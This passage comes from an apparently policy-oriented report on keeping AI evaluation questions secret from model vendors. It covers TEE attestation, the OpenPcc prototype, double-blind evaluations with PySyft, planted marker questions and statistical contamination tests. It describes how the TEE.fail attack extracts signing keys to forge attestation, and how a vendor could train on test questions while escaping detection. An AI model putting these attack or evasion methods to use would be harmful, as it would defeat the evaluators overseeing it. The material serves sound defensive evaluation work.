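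Attestation proves which software started, but not that the software is harmless. If the published program allows remote login, an administrator could log in after the machine has computed the hashes and change what the machine does. A program that sends classifier alerts to the vendor can also pass attestation. Somebody therefore has to read the code. If the vendor doesn't publish it, the evaluator can tell whether the software has changed since last week, but not what it does.

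The evaluator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which holds the system's root of trust and keeps the lowest layers of its software secret. A TEE does not hide metadata, so the vendor can still see whose account sent the requests, how many it sent, and when.

Companies have published designs for such services, but outsiders can only partly check them. Anthropic has published a white paper of design principles for confidential inference. *OpenPcc* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor Google had released the source code or the finished programs for its design. Apple, which runs such a service for its phones and computers, had released the finished programs but only part of the source code.

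### OpenPcc and the cost of protection

*OpenPcc*, published in June 2026, also presents an open-source prototype that runs on hardware anyone can buy, an Intel processor with a TEE and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The machine that runs the model creates a pair of keys when it starts and keeps the private one inside the TEE. An Intel service checks evidence from both the processor and the GPU, then signs a single token that covers both and includes a hash of the machine's public key. Without that hash, someone on the network could present a genuine token with their own key and read everything the customer sent.

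The customer's software checks the token's signature, the measurements and the key before it encrypts a prompt. A gateway forwards the encrypted prompt but cannot read it. Before sending the answer, the machine erases the prompt and the model's intermediate results.

The researchers measured how much the protections slowed the model by comparing the prototype with a similar service that had them switched off. They ran Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, under 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. With the protections on, the wait for the first token was 6.73% longer at the median, and the model then produced text 3.78% more slowly. The wait increased most, by 28.9%, for a single very short prompt. Attestation took about two seconds. Each attestation token lasts five minutes, so an hour-long test would need about 12 attestations, or 25 seconds in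 total.

The fixed overhead matters less with longer inputs and larger models. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reported less than 1% extra delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, though its code was an unaudited research prototype.

The gaps in *OpenPcc*'s security matter more than these delays, which an evaluator could easily accept. The prototype does not yet have a reproducible build, so an outsider cannot confirm that a hash belongs to the published code. It also lacks the planned relay that would hide the customer's network address. The paper's comparison table nevertheless gives the system full marks for both. The customer's software also accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", so a team with secret test questions should set a stricter rule.

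OpenPCC, a separate project with almost the same name, puts more effort into hiding who is asking. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) describes a standard that also tries to prevent payments and request timing from identifying a customer. If a vendor accepted such anonymous traffic, it would find it much harder to recognize an evaluator's account and serve it a special model.

### Attacks by whoever owns the hardware

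All of this depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret, and researchers have shown that a person with access to the machine can steal it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October 2025, a few weeks after researchers published two others.

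The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The team first learned what certain known values looked like when encrypted. They then watched which of those patterns appeared while an Intel processor in a fully updated machine signed a report, and used them to work out the processor's signing key. With the key, they could sign false reports for software that ran with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from another computer's GPU.

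AMD's processors are vulnerable to related attacks. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the problem on current processors with an update. Its older chips for personal computers changed the encrypted text on every write, but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped that defence in its server chips so that they could protect a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a second physical attack, Battering RAM, which makes two memory addresses point to the same location and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

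Some attacks need only software, not physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the secret behind the report-signing key from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An evaluator should therefore ask which processor a service uses as well as where that processor is.

Intel and AMD do not promise that these designs will withstand physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", which is awkward for an evaluator who wanted a TEE so as not to have to. What the hardware still protects depends on who owns it:

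- If the vendor owns the machines, attestation protects the questions from a careless logging setting or a curious employee. It does not protect them from a vendor prepared to commit fraud, because the vendor can send its own technicians into the building.
- If a cloud host owns them, the vendor would need the host's help, or would have to break in. This is better, unless the host is also the vendor.
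- If the evaluator owns them, the questions are safest, but now the vendor has reason to worry. The evaluator could use the same $1,000 device to steal the weights.

A site that neither side controls, with seals and cameras on the servers, would probably suit both. The evaluator would then need to confirm that the machine it is talking to is at that site. Sakurai proposes that the organization running a site sign a certificate for the identity number of each of its processors. A customer can check the certificate in about five milliseconds. This would stop an outsider from passing off their own machine as one of Google's, but it assumes that the organization is honest, so it offers no protection if Google is the attacker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a user has to judge a machine's surroundings separately from its attestation.

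### Hiding the questions and the weights from each other

A TEE can also hold confidential data from two organizations at once, and three projects have tried this. The vendor sends in its weights, the evaluator sends in its questions, and neither can see what the other sent. This could give the evaluator the main benefit of running the weights itself without the vendor handing them over.

| | Trask and colleagues | Schnabl and colleagues | *Double Blind Evals* |
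|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Model | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Secret prompts from two organizations |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud | One H100 GPU in Google's cloud |
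| Cost | 28 minutes, mostly spent on approvals | 2.2 times the cost without a TEE | Under 5% extra computing, a figure taken from NVIDIA |

The first and third projects used OpenMined's PySyft software. The vendor first provides a dummy version of the model, which the evaluator uses to write its scoring code. Each side reviews the other's code, and the TEE runs the code only if both approve. Either side may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. When the test ends, the agreed recipients get the results and the machine shuts down.

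In the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and AISI, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Everyone involved was on the same call and no real secrets were at stake, so a real evaluation would take longer. In the 2026 project, too, legal agreements and code review caused more delay than the hardware.

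*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a signed record, published by the TEE, that links hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. A customer can later ask for proof that the model answering its requests is the one that was tested. This would expose a vendor that tested one version and sold another.

Their prototype was slow because Amazon's TEE could not use GPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for a GPU. Ordinary processors without a TEE cost $2.61, and the paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares that price with the GPU's. If the 2,000 answers in the ammunition and fuel test averaged 500 tokens, one TEE machine would take more than six days and cost $58, while the GPU would take under an hour and a half and cost $1.20. The model also had to be compressed to fit, which probably helps explain why it scored 51.4%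 on a general knowledge test instead of 58.9%. The researchers expected a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary computing.

Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never given to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists government bodies among those who could benefit from such evaluations.

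Government evaluators should note how much this setup relied on trusting Google. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection because rewriting it would have taken too much work, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds exactly. Google, the vendor, also hosted the machine in its own cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. The technical report says a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, which is hard to reconcile with TEE.fail.

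The 2024 pilot divided these roles better, since Anthropic supplied the model, Microsoft supplied the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA supplied the attestation. A government could combine that division of roles with real secrets like those used in 2026. NIST's collaboration with OpenMined, which uses PySyft, might be a place to try this.

Model size remains a problem. Both GPU pilots used a single H100, but the largest models need many GPUs spread over several machines. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those GPUs could leak information about the model. But a TEE could allow tests that an ordinary API does not. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of hosting, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that lets an auditor record a model's internal activity while software limits what leaves the machine.

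### Planting marker questions

An evaluator whose vendor offers none of this can still look for traces of the test in the vendor's later models. One method is to plant markers, which are invented facts that appear only in the test. A question about fuel might mention that the depot at Port Merrow closes for stocktaking every 17 days. When the vendor releases its next model, the evaluator asks it how often the depot closes. A model that answers "every 17 days" may have trained on the question.

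The model may also have guessed. Models make things up, and some of what they make up looks exactly like a leak. hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) describes this difficulty in an investigation of whether Google's Gemini API leaked prompts between users.

The team can deal with this by choosing each marker's value at random from ten plausible ones. A model that was not trained on the marker then has a one-in-ten chance of matching it, however strongly it favours certain numbers. With 20 markers, it would match two on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. If a new model matched twelve, the result would be very unlikely to be chance. The team should decide how many matches would be suspicious before it questions the model, and use each marker only once, because the follow-up question shows the vendor which fact was the marker.

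A match still doesn't show who leaked the question. A contractor might have posted it online, or the cloud host might have kept it. The team can narrow this down by giving each recipient a different value. If Anthropic's API received "17 days" and Amazon's received "23 days", the number in the model's answer suggests which copy leaked.

Markers can also detect some kinds of reading. Evaluators can plant a document containing a web address on their own server that they have shared nowhere else. A request for that address shows that someone or something followed the link. It could be a person, a security scanner or the model's own browsing tool, so the team should turn off browsing tools first. This method would miss a careful reader who doesn't click the link.

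### Comparing used and fresh questions

The other method is to compare how a later model does on questions the vendor has received and on questions it has not. The team should write all the questions at the same time and choose at random which ones to send, so that the two groups are equally hard on average. If the team writes the unsent questions a year later, they may be harder, and the model could do worse on them even if the vendor kept its word.

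Suppose the team sent 200 questions to the vendor last year and kept 200 back. It now gives all 400 to the vendor's new model, which would answer about half correctly without any advantage. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real effect. That requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points here. Smaller gaps need many more questions.

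| True gap between used and fresh questions | Questions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 14 points | about 200 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |

At $500 a question, writing a test that could reliably detect a five-point gap would cost almost $1.6 million. The questions would also no longer be fresh once the team sent them to the vendor.

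A vendor could exploit many of the used questions without creating a 14-point gap. The inflation formula gives the gap as the share of used questions that the vendor exploited, multiplied by the improvement on those questions. Suppose the vendor kept only the 20 questions that a classifier had flagged, and its new model answers 90% of them correctly instead of 50%. With 200 questions in each group, the gap is 0.1 × 40, or 4 points, and the team would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting it.

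Pairing each used question with a fresh one on the same subject makes the comparison more precise. If the results within pairs had a correlation of 0.5, the team could detect a gap of about 10 points with 200 pairs, and would need about 785 pairs to detect 5 points. But the two questions in a pair should not be too similar. A vendor that trained on synthetic copies of the used questions might also improve on fresh questions that closely resemble them, so the most effective cheating could produce a smaller gap.

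A large gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the vendor broke its word. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a government that checks ten honest vendors has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one false alarm. The team can repeat the comparison with new questions before it accuses anyone. It can also run both groups of questions on an open-weight model that never received either. If that model shows the same gap, the used questions were probably easier.

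Finding no gap is much weaker evidence than finding one. The comparison can detect only a change in a model's answers, and a vendor can store every question for years without changing any model. It may have kept the questions for a later version, or used them to choose between versions that scored alike on both groups. A model can also train on a marker sentence and fail to repeat it, so that failure doesn't prove that the sentence stayed out of the training data.

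Neither method can detect most of what a human reader might do. If an employee had read the twenty questions about evacuating civilians from Madagascar and told a journalist about them, the next model would still have scored the same on both groups.
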